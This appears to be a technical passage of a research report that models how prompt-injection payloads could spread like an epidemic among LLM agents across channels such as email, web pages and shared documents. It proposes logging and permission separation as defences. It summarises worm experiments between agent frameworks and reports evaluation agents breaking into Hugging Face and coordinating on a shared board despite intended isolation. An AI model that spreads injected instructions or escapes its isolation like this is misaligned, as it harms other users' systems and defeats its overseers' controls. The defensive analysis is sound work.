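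### The Pilot Protocol

The Pilot Protocol is a network on which agents receive addresses and exchange encrypted messages. Two agents can communicate only after both agree to a trust link. The network's registry lists these links, whereas public A2A cards don't show which agents have worked together. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed a snapshot of all 626 agents registered as of 11 February 2026.

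The network had 1,567 links between different agents, or 5.01 per agent on average. The largest degree was 39, although this figure may include the agent's link to itself. Calin calls the distribution heavy-tailed but says the network is too small to identify a power law.

The branching factor follows from the paper's clustering figures. A *connected triple* is a node together with two of its neighbours, so a node of degree k is at the centre of k(k − 1)/2 of them. Calin reports 5,061 triangles, 13,168 "open triples" and a clustering coefficient of 0.384. These figures agree if 13,168 is the number of all connected triples, because 5,061/13,168 = 0.384. The sum of k(k − 1) is then twice 13,168, and the sum of the degrees is twice 1,567:

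⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩ = (2 × 13,168)/(2 × 1,567) ≈ 8.4

The SIR threshold is therefore about 0.12. A random network with the same mean degree has a threshold of 0.20, so the hubs lower it by only about 40%. The result doesn't depend on a single agent. Without the ten best-connected agents, the branching factor is still about 7, although this figure doesn't subtract the links that other agents would lose.

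The true threshold is probably somewhat higher because, with a clustering coefficient of 0.384, about three of the 8.4 onward links lead to agents that the previous sender could also have infected. An outbreak also cannot spread beyond the connected group where it starts, and the largest group has 412 agents.

A trust link is also evidence of access, not exposure, so the threshold for exposures is higher if most pairs never exchange a message.

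#### Did the agents choose these links?

Calin argues that most of the agents found and joined the network by themselves and then decided whom to trust, but he notes that some were deployed by hand and that the data don't show which ones. He wrote the protocol and his company runs the network, so an independent check would be valuable.

Several patterns suggest that scripts created at least some of the links. The registry assigns addresses in order of registration, and many links join agents with adjacent or nearly adjacent addresses. Three of the ten best-connected agents have consecutive addresses. Of the 626 agents, 401 had a trust link to themselves. Calin suggests that an automated set-up script might have given each agent a list of peers that included its own address.

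A scripted link carries a payload as well as any other if the agents use it. But when links are scripted, the degree distribution depends on the script, so it is weak evidence of the networks agents would form under another operator.

### Experiments in which agents choose partners

Experiments can record every message and start all the agents under known conditions. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied *preferential attachment*, in which nodes that already have many links attract more. In theory, this process can produce very large hubs. The networks in the study had 100 agents of two types, which differed in model or instructions. The agents answered questions together or debated, and each receiving agent decided how much communication to accept from each sender.

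Prominent types attracted more communication, partly because the program that chose which agents could meet favoured the type that had already communicated more. Within a type, the program chose agents at random, so a well-connected agent was no more likely to be chosen than any other of its type. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that individual agents would become hubs if they could search for partners themselves.

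The paper shows that instructions can matter more than a model's ability. Agents told to explain answers generally became more influential than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers used a stronger model. False claims also reached more of the network when they started with central agents. If a company uses its cheapest model for the agents that all the others consult, those agents may be the easiest to mislead.

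#### From many contacts to a few

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents no task and no list of partners. Each agent had a personality and a memory, and could use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The researchers ran the experiment ten times from identical starting conditions.

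In the first hours almost all the agents were in contact with others, but in every run communication then narrowed to a few lasting pairs. The researchers called a pair lasting once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row, and each agent had 3.2 lasting partners on average. A pair that had recently begun talking stopped in the next hour 57% of the time, and a silent pair resumed in only 1.4% of hours.

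The number of lasting partners depends heavily on the model. With the same personalities, agents had an average of 2.6 lasting partners out of a possible 49 on Llama 4 Scout, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last two figures come from one run each. If every agent had the average number of partners and used no other contacts, the SIR threshold would be about 0.45 for the original model and 0.026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Changing the model can therefore lower the threshold about seventeenfold without creating hubs, because the agents keep talking to more of their colleagues.

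Counting only lasting pairs also misses much of the exposure, because a payload that arrived in the first hours could reach many agents through contacts that later ended. Alisch and colleagues say the agents may have narrowed their contacts because they had no goal. The researchers expect broader networks when agents share a task or need to coordinate.

### One board with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one shared board.

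The board gave each agent a possible path to about 1,200 others, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. A network drawn from the intended permissions would have had no links between them.

Each message or file on the board should be a separate resource, because a board with 70,000 items is too large for an agent to read at once. Counted as a single resource, the board would have very many readers and writers, and a payload on it could cause one large burst. With separate resources, the formula for retrieval stores, R = T_w · T_r · a, applies if the agents that read the most did not also write the most widely read items. The total does not show how many items each agent read, but if each read only 1%, or about 700 items, the critical value of T_w · T_r would be about 0.0014, even if all the agents were equally active.

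## Combining overlapping channels into one threshold

The thresholds so far apply to one channel at a time, but an agent may take in a payload from a web page and pass it on by email. Studying each channel separately would miss the link between the infection and its onward spread, so both channels can look safe while a payload keeps moving between them.

A *multiplex network* has one set of nodes joined by several kinds of link, and the links of each kind form a *layer*. Here the nodes are agents and the layers are channels, so an agent that uses email, the web and a shared drive is one node in three layers.

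### The channel table

Let K_ij be the expected number of agents newly infected through channel j by one agent infected through channel i. The rows of this table show the channel through which the payload reached an agent, and the columns show the channel through which the agent passed it on. Each diagonal entry describes spread within a single channel and so equals the R of that channel alone, while the other entries describe spread from one channel to another.

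Suppose research agents read web pages and email their findings, while publishing agents read email and update web pages. On average, an agent infected through the web writes emails that nine other agents read and web pages that two others read. An agent infected by email writes emails that two others read and web pages that nine others read. The table below assumes that the payload passes to each reader with probability 0.1.

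| Infected through | New infections through the web | New infections by email |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Email | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If 100 agents catch the payload from the web, they infect 20 others through the web and 90 by email. Those 110 agents infect 85 through the web and 36 by email, or 121 in total. The outbreak grows by 10% per generation, although in either channel alone it would shrink by 80%.

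The long-run growth factor is the table's largest eigenvalue, and spread is possible when it exceeds 1. For two channels it is

Λ = ½ [K₁₁ + K₂₂ + √((K₁₁ − K₂₂)² + 4K₁₂K₂₁)]

which gives 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 in the example. If both diagonal entries are below 1, a payload can spread only when K₁₂K₂₁ is greater than (1 − K₁₁)(1 − K₂₂). Here the two sides are 0.81 and 0.64. The crossings enter as a product because the payload has to come back to the channel it left.

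*Multiple routes transmitted epidemics on multiplex networks* (2013) describes the threshold for two channels as a set of pairs of transmissibilities (T₁, T₂), one for each channel, rather than a single critical value. For two independent random layers averaging six and four links per agent, the pairs satisfy 6T₁ + 4T₂ = 1. A payload that crosses 10% of the links in the first layer can therefore spread if it crosses more than 10% of those in the second.

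#### Filling in the entries

An analyst with read and write logs can calculate the entries from the formula for R, by taking an agent's reads from one channel and its writes from another:

K_ij = T_w · T_r · (⟨r_i w_j⟩/⟨r_i⟩ over agents) · (⟨wr⟩/⟨w⟩ over the resources of channel j)

Here r_i is the number of resources an agent reads in channel i, and w_j is the number it writes to in channel j.

T_w may depend on both channels. An agent that receives a payload by email might put it in a reply more readily than in a web post. Min, Gwak and colleagues (2013), in *Layer-switching cost and optimality in information spreading on multiplex networks*, include this dependence in an SIR model and derive a table of the same form. Their example is a person who reads news on Twitter and is more likely to repeat it there than by email.

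Among payloads with the same average infection rate, a larger penalty for switching channels raised the threshold when the two layers were equally dense. When one layer had three times as many links as the other, a larger penalty lowered the threshold and so made an outbreak easier, because more of the transmission took place in the denser layer. Well above the threshold, however, it reduced the number of people reached.

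When one agent can infect another through two channels, adding the channels together overcounts, because the table counts new infections and an agent can be infected only once in SIR. If an agent has five colleagues and can infect each with probability 0.4 by email and 0.4 through a shared document, adding the channels gives 4 infections. The correct number is 5 × (1 − 0.6²), or 3.2.

### When the same agents are hubs in both channels

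For example, an email channel and a web channel could each have a strength of 0.6 by itself, with two-way links and the same degree distribution. Here T is 0.02, the branching factor within each channel is 30 and agents have an average of five links per channel. How much the channels reinforce each other depends on how many web links an agent has when a payload reaches it by email.

| Hubs in the two channels | Average web links of an agent reached by email | Crossing entry | Largest eigenvalue |
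|---|---|---|---|
| The same agents, with the same degrees | 31 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Unrelated | 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Separate, with no agent in both channels | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The combined value thus ranges from 0.6 to about 1.2. In the mean-field SIS model, the upper end is exactly the sum of the two strengths, 1.2. In SIR it is higher by T, because an agent infected by email has used up one of its email links but none of its web links. For this degree distribution, the eigenvalue passes 1 when the correlation between agents' email and web degrees exceeds about 0.58. An analyst who knows each channel's degree distribution but not which agents have many links in both can't tell whether the payload would spread.

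In *Correlated multiplexity and connectivity of multiplex random networks*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2011) studied the same effect in random layers without heavy tails. They asked how many links per node each layer needs, on average, to connect a large share of the nodes, which is equivalent to an epidemic in which every link transmits. The threshold was 0.5 when a node's degrees in the two layers were unrelated. It rose to 0.84 when the best-connected nodes in one layer were the worst-connected in the other, and fell to zero when each node had the same degree in both. With matching degrees, any node with a link in one layer also has one in the other, so a chain that arrives through one layer can always continue through the other.

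Matching degrees also made the connected group smaller once links were plentiful. With an average of 1.2 links per layer, the equations predict that the group contains about 70% of nodes when degrees match, 88% when they are unrelated and all nodes when they are opposed.

When reading and writing are separate, the relevant hubs are agents that read a lot in one channel and write a lot in another. The sum of the two channels' strengths is then no longer an upper limit on the eigenvalue. In the example with research and publishing agents, the strengths add up to 0.4, but the eigenvalue is 1.1.

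This matters for a shortcut that Rozan, Simoy and colleagues (2025) propose for SIR in *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks*. They calculate the basic reproduction number as the largest eigenvalue of a two-layer matrix, then approximate it by adding the layers' separate values. The sum is never too low in their model, but the model assumes two-way links and unrelated degrees, so the sum can be far too low for agents.

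### What the published models assume

#### Separate networks with links between them

Saumell-Mendiola, Serrano and Boguñá (2012), in *Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks*, studied two networks with different nodes but some links between them, as when some agents at one company exchange messages with agents at another. Using a mean-field SIS model, they showed that an infection can persist across the whole system even if neither network, nor the links between them, could sustain it alone. *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014), a review, reports that several other approaches to SIS reach the same conclusion.

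Where the connecting links attach matters as much as how many there are. Suppose two identical networks each operate at 80% of their own threshold. Their nodes average ten internal links, with the exponential degree distribution that Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues used. By their formula, the infection persists if nodes average about six external links placed at random, or about 2.4 if each node's external links are proportional to its internal ones. Two companies whose agents correspond at random could therefore stay below the threshold, but cross it if the same number of links mainly joined their busiest agents.

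Simulations with a million nodes per network confirmed the pattern. The simulated thresholds differed systematically from the mean-field prediction, falling between it and the prediction of a version that, like the SIR formula, leaves out the link through which a node was infected.

SIR and SIS models differ when only one network is above its threshold. In the SIS model, Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues found that an infection that persists in one network also persists in the other. In SIR, *Epidemics on Interconnected Networks* (2012) finds a mixed phase, in which one network has an epidemic and the other has only isolated infections. This is probably because an SIS infection keeps sending new cases across the links, while an SIR epidemic passes through once and ends. For agents that keep rereading contaminated files, a weak link between two companies is therefore a lasting source of infection.

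#### One dominant channel

Cozzo, Baños and colleagues (2013) modelled SIS contagion on layers that share nodes in *Contact-based Social Contagion in Multiplex Networks*. A person can be active on one platform and inactive on another, and activity crosses between a person's accounts at its own rate. If one layer has a much larger eigenvalue than the other, it almost entirely determines the threshold for the whole system. This held in their example of two power-law layers, with exponents 2.3 and 3.0, even when activity crossed between accounts as easily as it spread within a layer. The dominant layer also lowered the level at which activity took hold in the other layer.

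If the two layers have similar eigenvalues, crossings between them lower the threshold. The size of the drop depends on whether the same people are central in both. A sparse layer can also dominate if its members make contact often enough, so an analyst who counts links but ignores how often they are used could guard the wrong channel.

Cozzo and colleagues also merged the layers into one network and found that this made the threshold too low and as much as doubled the estimated share of people infected. Merging channels leaves out how hard it is to cross between them, much as projection leaves out the resources.

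Later work supports the idea of a dominant layer, within limits. *Correlation-Based Diagnostics of Social Contagion Dynamics in Multiplex Networks* (2026) finds that activity stays largely confined to the dominant layer when crossings between layers are weak and the other layer is below its own threshold. *Epidemic spreading on time-varying multiplex networks* (2018) studies contacts that change over time. Having more nodes that belong to both layers lowered the threshold considerably when the layers were equally well connected, but the effect was negligible once one layer had about three times the connectivity of the other.

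These results do not apply to the example with research and publishing agents, because its crossings are stronger than the spread within either channel. An analyst should check how strong the crossings are before concentrating on one channel.

#### Infected in one channel or in all

The 2026 review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* distinguishes models like Cozzo and colleagues' from models of disease, in which a person infected through one layer is immediately infectious in all layers. An agent that keeps one memory for all its work is closer to the disease model. If an agent instead handles email and web tasks in separate sessions with no shared memory, it is effectively two agents, and its crossing entries are zero.

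According to the review, studies of the disease version have found no remarkable differences from a single network. That makes sense if links are two-way and equally infectious, because the type of link then doesn't affect how the payload spreads. But when agents' read and write permissions differ by channel, the type of link determines where a payload can go next.

#### Agents that use only some channels

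Buono, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemics in partially overlapped multiplex networks*, modelled SIR on two layers that share only a fraction q of their nodes. They assumed the same transmissibility in both layers and chose the shared nodes at random. For random layers with averages of six and four links, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Share of nodes in both layers | Threshold |
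|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.164 |
| 50% | 0.131 |
| All | 0.100 |

A small overlap hardly changes the denser layer's threshold but strongly affects the sparser layer, whose threshold alone would be 0.25. Even a few shared nodes let an epidemic spread from the denser layer to the sparser one, although the sparser layer then has a smaller share of infections. If one layer's degree distribution has a power-law tail with exponent 2.5 and no upper limit, the threshold is zero whatever the overlap.

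The assumption of random overlap is probably too optimistic for a workplace, where the agents with access to several channels may also be the busiest in each. If so, a 10% overlap could include most of the hubs and lower the threshold much more than the formula predicts.

An analyst who knows the actual links does not need the averages. *Effect of the Interconnected Network Structure on the Epidemic Threshold* (2013) gives the SIS threshold for two linked networks as the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of the combined link matrix. In that matrix, links between the networks are weighted by their relative infection rate.

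### Evidence that agents connect channels

The number of channels per agent matters because crossings quickly outnumber the diagonal entries. With seven channels, 42 of the table's 49 entries are crossings. If every entry were 0.15, the eigenvalue would be 0.3 for two channels and 1.05 for seven. The eigenvalue would not grow this way if each agent divided a fixed amount of writing among more channels.

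Most MCP users in the Zuplo survey had configured two to seven servers. That is only a rough guide to the number of channels, since two servers may lead to the same mailbox and some servers cannot write. The Comet data combine all users, so they can't show how often one person's agent reads in one channel and writes in another.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, provide evidence that worms can spread between different kinds of agent software. They tested three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withheld, using their own accounts and isolated workspaces. In one test, a payload passed through a chain of three infected agents that ran on different frameworks and shared a messaging channel, without anyone having to intervene after the first message.

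The payload passed between agents running on different frameworks, but always through messages. Each agent stored it in its own files between receiving and sending it. The test therefore shows that a payload can spread between agents that share a channel even when they run different software. It does not measure a crossing from one channel to another, such as from the web to email, and a chain of three agents is too short to estimate any entry in the table.

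### Separating permissions by channel

An operator can change the table by restricting which channels an agent may write to after it reads from a given channel. For example, if agents that read the web cannot send email, the web-to-email entry becomes zero. The next table shows how this and other measures affect the example with research and publishing agents.

| Measure | Entries that change | Largest eigenvalue |
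|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.1 |
| Stop spread within each channel | Both diagonal entries fall to 0 | 0.9 |
| Have people check emails from agents that read the web, and stop 70% of contaminated ones | Web to email falls to 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Bar agents that read the web from sending email | Web to email falls to 0 | 0.2 |

Blocking the crossing between channels in one direction is more effective than stopping all spread within both channels, because every payload that alternates between the two has to use that crossing. If the crossing from the web to email is blocked, a payload that starts in email can still reach the web but cannot return. An outbreak that begins with one agent infected by email then ends after about 2.7 infections on average, including the first.

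How well the measure works depends on which agents are exempt. If a tenth of the agents keep both permissions and account for a tenth of the crossings, the web-to-email entry is 0.09 and the eigenvalue is 0.48. If the exempt agents are hubs that account for 80% of the crossings, the entry is 0.72 and the eigenvalue is still just above 1.

A third channel can completely undo the separation. Suppose research agents can no longer send email but can write to shared documents, and other agents read those documents and send email. If the web-to-document, document-to-email and email-to-web entries are all 0.9, the diagonal entries are 0.2 and the rest are zero, the eigenvalue is 1.1 again, so the operator has only made the route longer. Permissions therefore have to break every cycle in the table, including those that pass through several agents.

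Some services also move text between channels without an agent. When an agent comments on a GitHub issue, GitHub may email the comment to everyone who follows the issue. An agent without permission to send email can still infect others by email, and the table should count those infections in the email column.

Zha and Wang tested a simpler restriction in one of their frameworks. When they disabled messaging, which was the only route between agents in that set-up, the payload remained in the infected agent's files but did not spread. When they disabled file writing instead, the payload could still spread but did not persist.

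## Collecting the data that would settle the question

To fill in the channel table, an analyst needs to know what the same agents read and wrote in every channel. No published data set appears to contain this. Systems such as mail servers, search indexes and code hosts already log most of the events, but each records only its own part, and they often use different names for the same agent.

### Who holds the records

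| Source | Links it shows | Who holds it | Researchers' access | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-provider tool-call logs | Text that tools put into a model's context, and what the model wrote through tools | Model providers | Aggregates, by agreement with the provider | Agents on other providers' models, and often which calls came from the same agent |
| Tool gateways, which pass on requests from many agents | Which agent called which tool, and sometimes which record it used | Gateway companies, and firms that run their own | Published totals | Calls that bypass the gateway |
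| Hosted-server logs | Every caller of one server, and the records each read or changed | The server's operator | By agreement with the operator | What the callers do elsewhere |
| Mail and chat audit logs | Senders and recipients, and sometimes the files an assistant used | The organisation and its software supplier | By agreement with the organisation | Outsiders' other contacts |
| Retrieval logs | Which passages each search returned | The operator of the index | A few public releases, such as the week of university requests | Usually, who wrote each passage |
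| Web-network logs | Page requests by agents that identify themselves | Site owners and network companies such as Cloudflare | Published totals | Undeclared agents and readers of cached copies |
| Package downloads | Installations of a tool | npm and PyPI | Public | Calls, hosted servers and all contact between agents |
| Public agent sites | Who posted and who answered | The sites and independent archives | Public | Agents that read without answering |
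| Incident reports | Contacts among the agents involved | The affected companies and their investigators | Published summaries | Ordinary days, and incidents that nobody noticed |

Model providers can best observe exposure, because everything an agent reads passes through the model. But they can't always tell which agent is reading. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and analysed each one separately, because Anthropic can't reliably group a customer's requests into sessions. If one call fetched a web page and another sent an email, the data can't show whether the same agent made both. Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but that covers only one product.

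In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and they received the resulting categories and percentages without seeing the conversations themselves. Anthropic has released these aggregates, but calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive. A study of contacts would need a different calculation, because it has to match conversations that used the same resource instead of sorting them by topic.

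Gateways have published even less about contacts. OpenRouter is a gateway that lets developers call many providers' models. Its data in Stein's overview of usage studies are shares of tokens by task and region. Tool calls made up about 15% of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, but a token share doesn't show how many agents read the same record.

Public traces of coding agents are more detailed. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released traces from its research group's everyday work, along with the software for collecting them. SyFI, the project's data site, now lists 52 users, 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls. *SWE-chat* has 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls from developers working in public repositories. Such traces can show how many resources an agent writes to after a read. They are less useful for counting a document's readers, because traces from 52 people's agents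 can't show that a document has 5,000 readers.

### What current logs record about a resource

Microsoft 365's audit records contain much of the data needed for a threshold calculation. According to Microsoft's documentation, they identify the agent, list each file, email or message that Copilot used, and show whether Copilot read, created or modified it. They also show whether the software detected a prompt injection in that resource. An organisation could therefore count how many agents read a flagged resource, at least for the attacks that the detector catches.

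The records have gaps that can affect a count of links. In an example in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, a user works with Copilot in Word, but the list of accessed resources is empty. The open document appears only in a separate field, so an analyst has to combine the two. In August 2025, Zack Korman reported that Copilot could use a file's contents without the record naming the file. Microsoft fixed this, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found the file correctly listed in a test. Logs from before the fix may still be missing some reads. The documented fields for a resource also don't include its version.

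OpenTelemetry is a more general, open standard for recording what software does. According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a record of a search should identify the data source where applicable. The identifiers of the documents returned, and the arguments and results of tool calls, are recorded only if the operator opts in.

OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists an attribute for a resource's address, but that attribute applies to requests to read or subscribe to an MCP resource. If an agent fetches a GitHub comment with an ordinary tool call, the opt-in fields may be the only record of which comment it fetched. The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

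### The smallest useful record

A log needs six fields, and none of them contains the text itself.

| Field | Example | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's pseudonym | A-4417 | Hubs appear or disappear |
| Resource's pseudonym and version | R-90215, version 7 | A read seems to expose an agent to text that someone had already deleted |
| Action | Read or write | A page that only distributes text looks like one that relays it |
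| Channel | Email | The crossings between channels are unknown |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 14:05 | Reads count as contacts even if they came before the write |
| Whether the text reached the model's context (reads only) | Yes | Access counts as exposure |

The pseudonym should stay the same across all channels and across all sessions that share a memory. For a retrieval store, the resource recorded should be the passage. The codes should be generated with a secret key, because anyone can reverse an ordinary hash of a web address by hashing likely addresses and checking for a match.

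The software that assembles the agent's context should write the record, since a network operator may not be able to see what agents send. On the Pilot Protocol, for example, Calin could see trust links but not the encrypted messages. Storage is a minor problem because 2,000 agents each making 500 reads and writes a day for 12 weeks would produce 84 million log entries, or about 8 gigabytes at 100 bytes each.

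### Correcting for missing data

Suppose a log includes each link of an undirected network independently with probability p. A node with k links then shows K of them. Both links in any pair survive with probability p², so

⟨K⟩ = p⟨k⟩ and ⟨K(K − 1)⟩ = p²⟨k(k − 1)⟩

⟨K(K − 1)⟩/⟨K⟩ = p · ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩

With a sample of a fraction p, the measured branching factor is p times the true one. In a 10% sample, a true branching factor of 50 is measured as 5, and the estimated threshold is ten times too high. Dividing the measured branching factor by p corrects the error on average.

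The error is larger in an agent–resource network that separates reads from writes, because missing read links lower the resources' factor and missing write links lower the agents' factor. If the log contains a random tenth of each type of link, the product of the two factors is a hundredth of its true value.

Sampling agents is safer than sampling links. If an organisation logs everything done by a random tenth of its agents, the read and write counts for those agents are complete. Only the resources lose nine-tenths of their readers, so the product is ten times too low, compared with a hundred times for a 10% sample of links. This holds if the analyst leaves out pairs in which an agent reads its own writing. However, a 10% sample of agents has a 90% chance of missing any particular hub agent, and dividing by the sampling fraction p can't restore it. The organisation should therefore log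 all the agents that read and write the most, and sample only the rest.

Sampling individual log entries misses rarely used links more often than heavily used ones. In a 10% sample of entries, a link that an agent used once has a 10% chance of appearing, while one it used 20 times has an 88% chance. Anthropic's sample of tool calls has a similar bias, because agents that make many calls are overrepresented.

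The correction also fails if the data are not missing at random. In the Moltbook archive that Eziz analysed, 906 of 223,317 comments lacked an author, but they came from 254 threads in which every comment author was missing. Dividing by 0.996, the share of comments with an author, would not recover those threads.

#### Contacts outside the server

A complete log from one server can still miss most of an agent's contacts, as the Kiel email logs did for outside addresses. The missing share differs from agent to agent, so no single sampling rate corrects for it. The analyst can calculate the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix from the recorded links and report it as a minimum, because adding the missing links can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

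#### Merged and split identities

Suppose an assistant with one memory reads from 50 resources and writes to 50. It adds 50 × 50 = 2,500 to the sum used to calculate the agents' mixed moment, which multiplies each agent's read count by its write count. If the assistant appears in the log under a new identifier in each of 50 sessions, with one read and one write per session, those identifiers together add only 50. The opposite error occurs when 50 separate agents log in through one service account and look like a single hub.

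Logs can also mix an agent's actions with a person's. On an event page by Sarah_Gilbert (2024), a Microsoft employee explained that the audit log attributes the files Copilot accesses to the user. Without a separate marker for the agent's actions, a document that the user opened but never showed to Copilot would count as an exposure. If the organisation isn't sure which sessions share a memory, it should calculate the threshold both with the sessions merged and with them split.

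### A study one organisation could run

#### Logging and calculation

A company could log its agents for 12 weeks, count what they write in the first four, and track reads of that text until the end. This gives every counted write at least eight weeks to be read. The company should also track what each agent writes after reading the text, for as long as the agent retains it. Existing logs may already cover 12 weeks, since Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives Microsoft's retention period as up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence.

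For each channel, the analyst computes the reader–writer mixed moment of its resources, and for each pair of channels, the corresponding moment of the agents. These moments determine the entries of the channel table when both transmissibilities, T_w and T_r, are set to 1. If the transmissibilities are the same in all channels, the critical value of T_w · T_r is one divided by the table's largest eigenvalue.

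The analyst then repeats the calculation without the top resources and agents, as in the test for heavy tails. Finally, the analyst recalculates with the same number of links spread evenly over all agents and resources, which shows how low the threshold would be without hubs.

#### Tracing harmless markers

Logs show that software passed a document to an agent, but not necessarily which part reached the model or whether the agent used it. To find out, the company can put a unique marker, such as a random reference number, in each of several hundred documents, emails and records. The markers contain no instructions. A program then searches the agents' contexts and later writing for the markers, and saves only which marker it found, when and where.

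Suppose the log has 250 reads of marked resources, and the markers reached the model's context in 160 of them. In the other 90, the agent received a different passage or none. If the program also finds markers in 40 contexts with no logged read, there were 200 exposures, and the log recorded 160 of them, or 80%. The company can then count 64% of logged reads as exposures and use 0.8 as p in the correction for missing read links.

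If a marker turns up in an agent's own writing, that agent is passing on ordinary text. Agents often summarise, which may drop a reference number but keep the content, so some markers should be unusual but accurate phrases. If none of 300 exposures to a marker leads to a copy, the true copying rate is probably below 1%.

The rate at which agents copy markers doesn't measure the transmissibility of a payload. A payload could spread more easily because it contains instructions to copy it, or less easily because a filter may stop it and let a marker through. Measuring T_w and T_r requires a separate test with copies of the agents on an isolated network. The markers are more useful for comparing hubs with other resources. If much less of a document with 1,000 readers enters each reader's context than of a document with ten, its reader count overstates its effect.

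The markers should stay out of documents that go to customers, and the company should remove them afterwards.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

A contact log can reveal sensitive information even if it contains no message text. It may show that an employee's assistant opened a disciplinary policy and then wrote to a lawyer. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep these logs secret, since a gateway's log shows who its customers are and how much they use each tool.

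Releasing redacted transcripts takes a lot of work and doesn't remove every risk. *ACT-2.5B* is a collection of 26,999 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to publication. Of the 200 sessions in a sample meant for early release, 17 were withheld after screening, 15 of them following a review of embedded images. Redaction can also erase the record of how agents are connected. If it replaces every file name with the same blank, nobody can tell which agents read the same file.

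An organisation could avoid these problems by calculating the results itself and publishing only

- the number of resources in each combination of reader count and writer count, by channel;
- the mixed moments for resources and agents, before and after removing the top nodes;
- the number of agents that use each pair of channels, with the moment that links reads in one to writes in the other;
- the marker results for hubs and for other resources;
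- the number of agents, the logging period, the estimated p and the rule for identifying an agent.

The first item has to pair each resource's number of readers with its number of writers, because separate histograms don't show whether the resources with the most readers also have the most writers. Grouping the counts into ranges such as 8 to 15 and 16 to 31 hides the exact values but still gives the product of readers and writers for each resource to within a factor of four.

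Publishers of statistics often suppress small groups so that their members can't be identified. Here that would remove the hubs, because a company may have only one document with 40,000 readers, and everyone there would recognise it. Calculating the moments of the distribution of readers per document before suppressing anything keeps the hubs' contribution, and adding random noise to the published moments can make the hubs harder to identify.

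In the earlier example with 1,000 agents and 200 writers on the large resource, the sum of writers times readers is 232,000. Suppose the rules allow each agent at most five reads and one write, and each resource at most 1,000 readers and 200 writers. Adding or removing one agent then changes the sum by about 2,000 at most. Noise of that size would hide whether any one agent took part, and would usually change the result by about 1%. But if the limits are lower than the real counts of the largest hubs, the published figure will leave out part of their effect.

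Ratios also reveal less commercial information than totals. An average of 88 readers per write, for example, doesn't show whether a service has 100 customers or 10,000.

### Criteria for a verdict

The organisation should set its criteria before anyone sees the results. Here "near-threshold-free" means that a payload could spread even if it passed from one agent to another only once in 1,000 contacts. The cut-offs below are proposals, and results that fall between those in the two columns would leave the question open.

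| Measurement | Supports near-threshold-free spread through hubs | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical T_w · T_r for all channels, corrected for missing data | Below 0.001 | Above 0.05 |
| The same value without the top ten resources and top ten agents | Below 0.01 | Above 0.05 |
| The critical value compared with that of evenly spread links | At least ten times lower | Less than two times lower |
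| Agents' writing on the most-read resources | Many agents write there, and the mixed moment is far above the product of the average counts | Few or no agents write there |
| Markers in hubs | Reach the model about as often per logged read as markers elsewhere | Reach it less often, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of readers |
| Organisations of different sizes | The critical value keeps falling as size increases | The critical value levels off |

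The first row shows whether a payload that nearly always fails could spread at all. If that value is below 0.001 but the third row gives evidence against hubs, the value is low because agents have very many contacts, and guarding a few popular resources would achieve little. If the value is low in the first row but not in the second, a few nodes produced the low value, and it is a better guide to SIS models than to SIR models.

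Data from one company at one size are enough to test the first five rows but not the last. The company can't imitate a smaller one by sampling its own network, because a random tenth of its agents gives a product ten times smaller whether or not the tail is heavy. Testing growth requires the same aggregates from companies with, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 agents, or from one company as it expands. The models, the logging period and the rule for identifying agents should also be as similar as possible, since any of them could change the critical value as much as size does.
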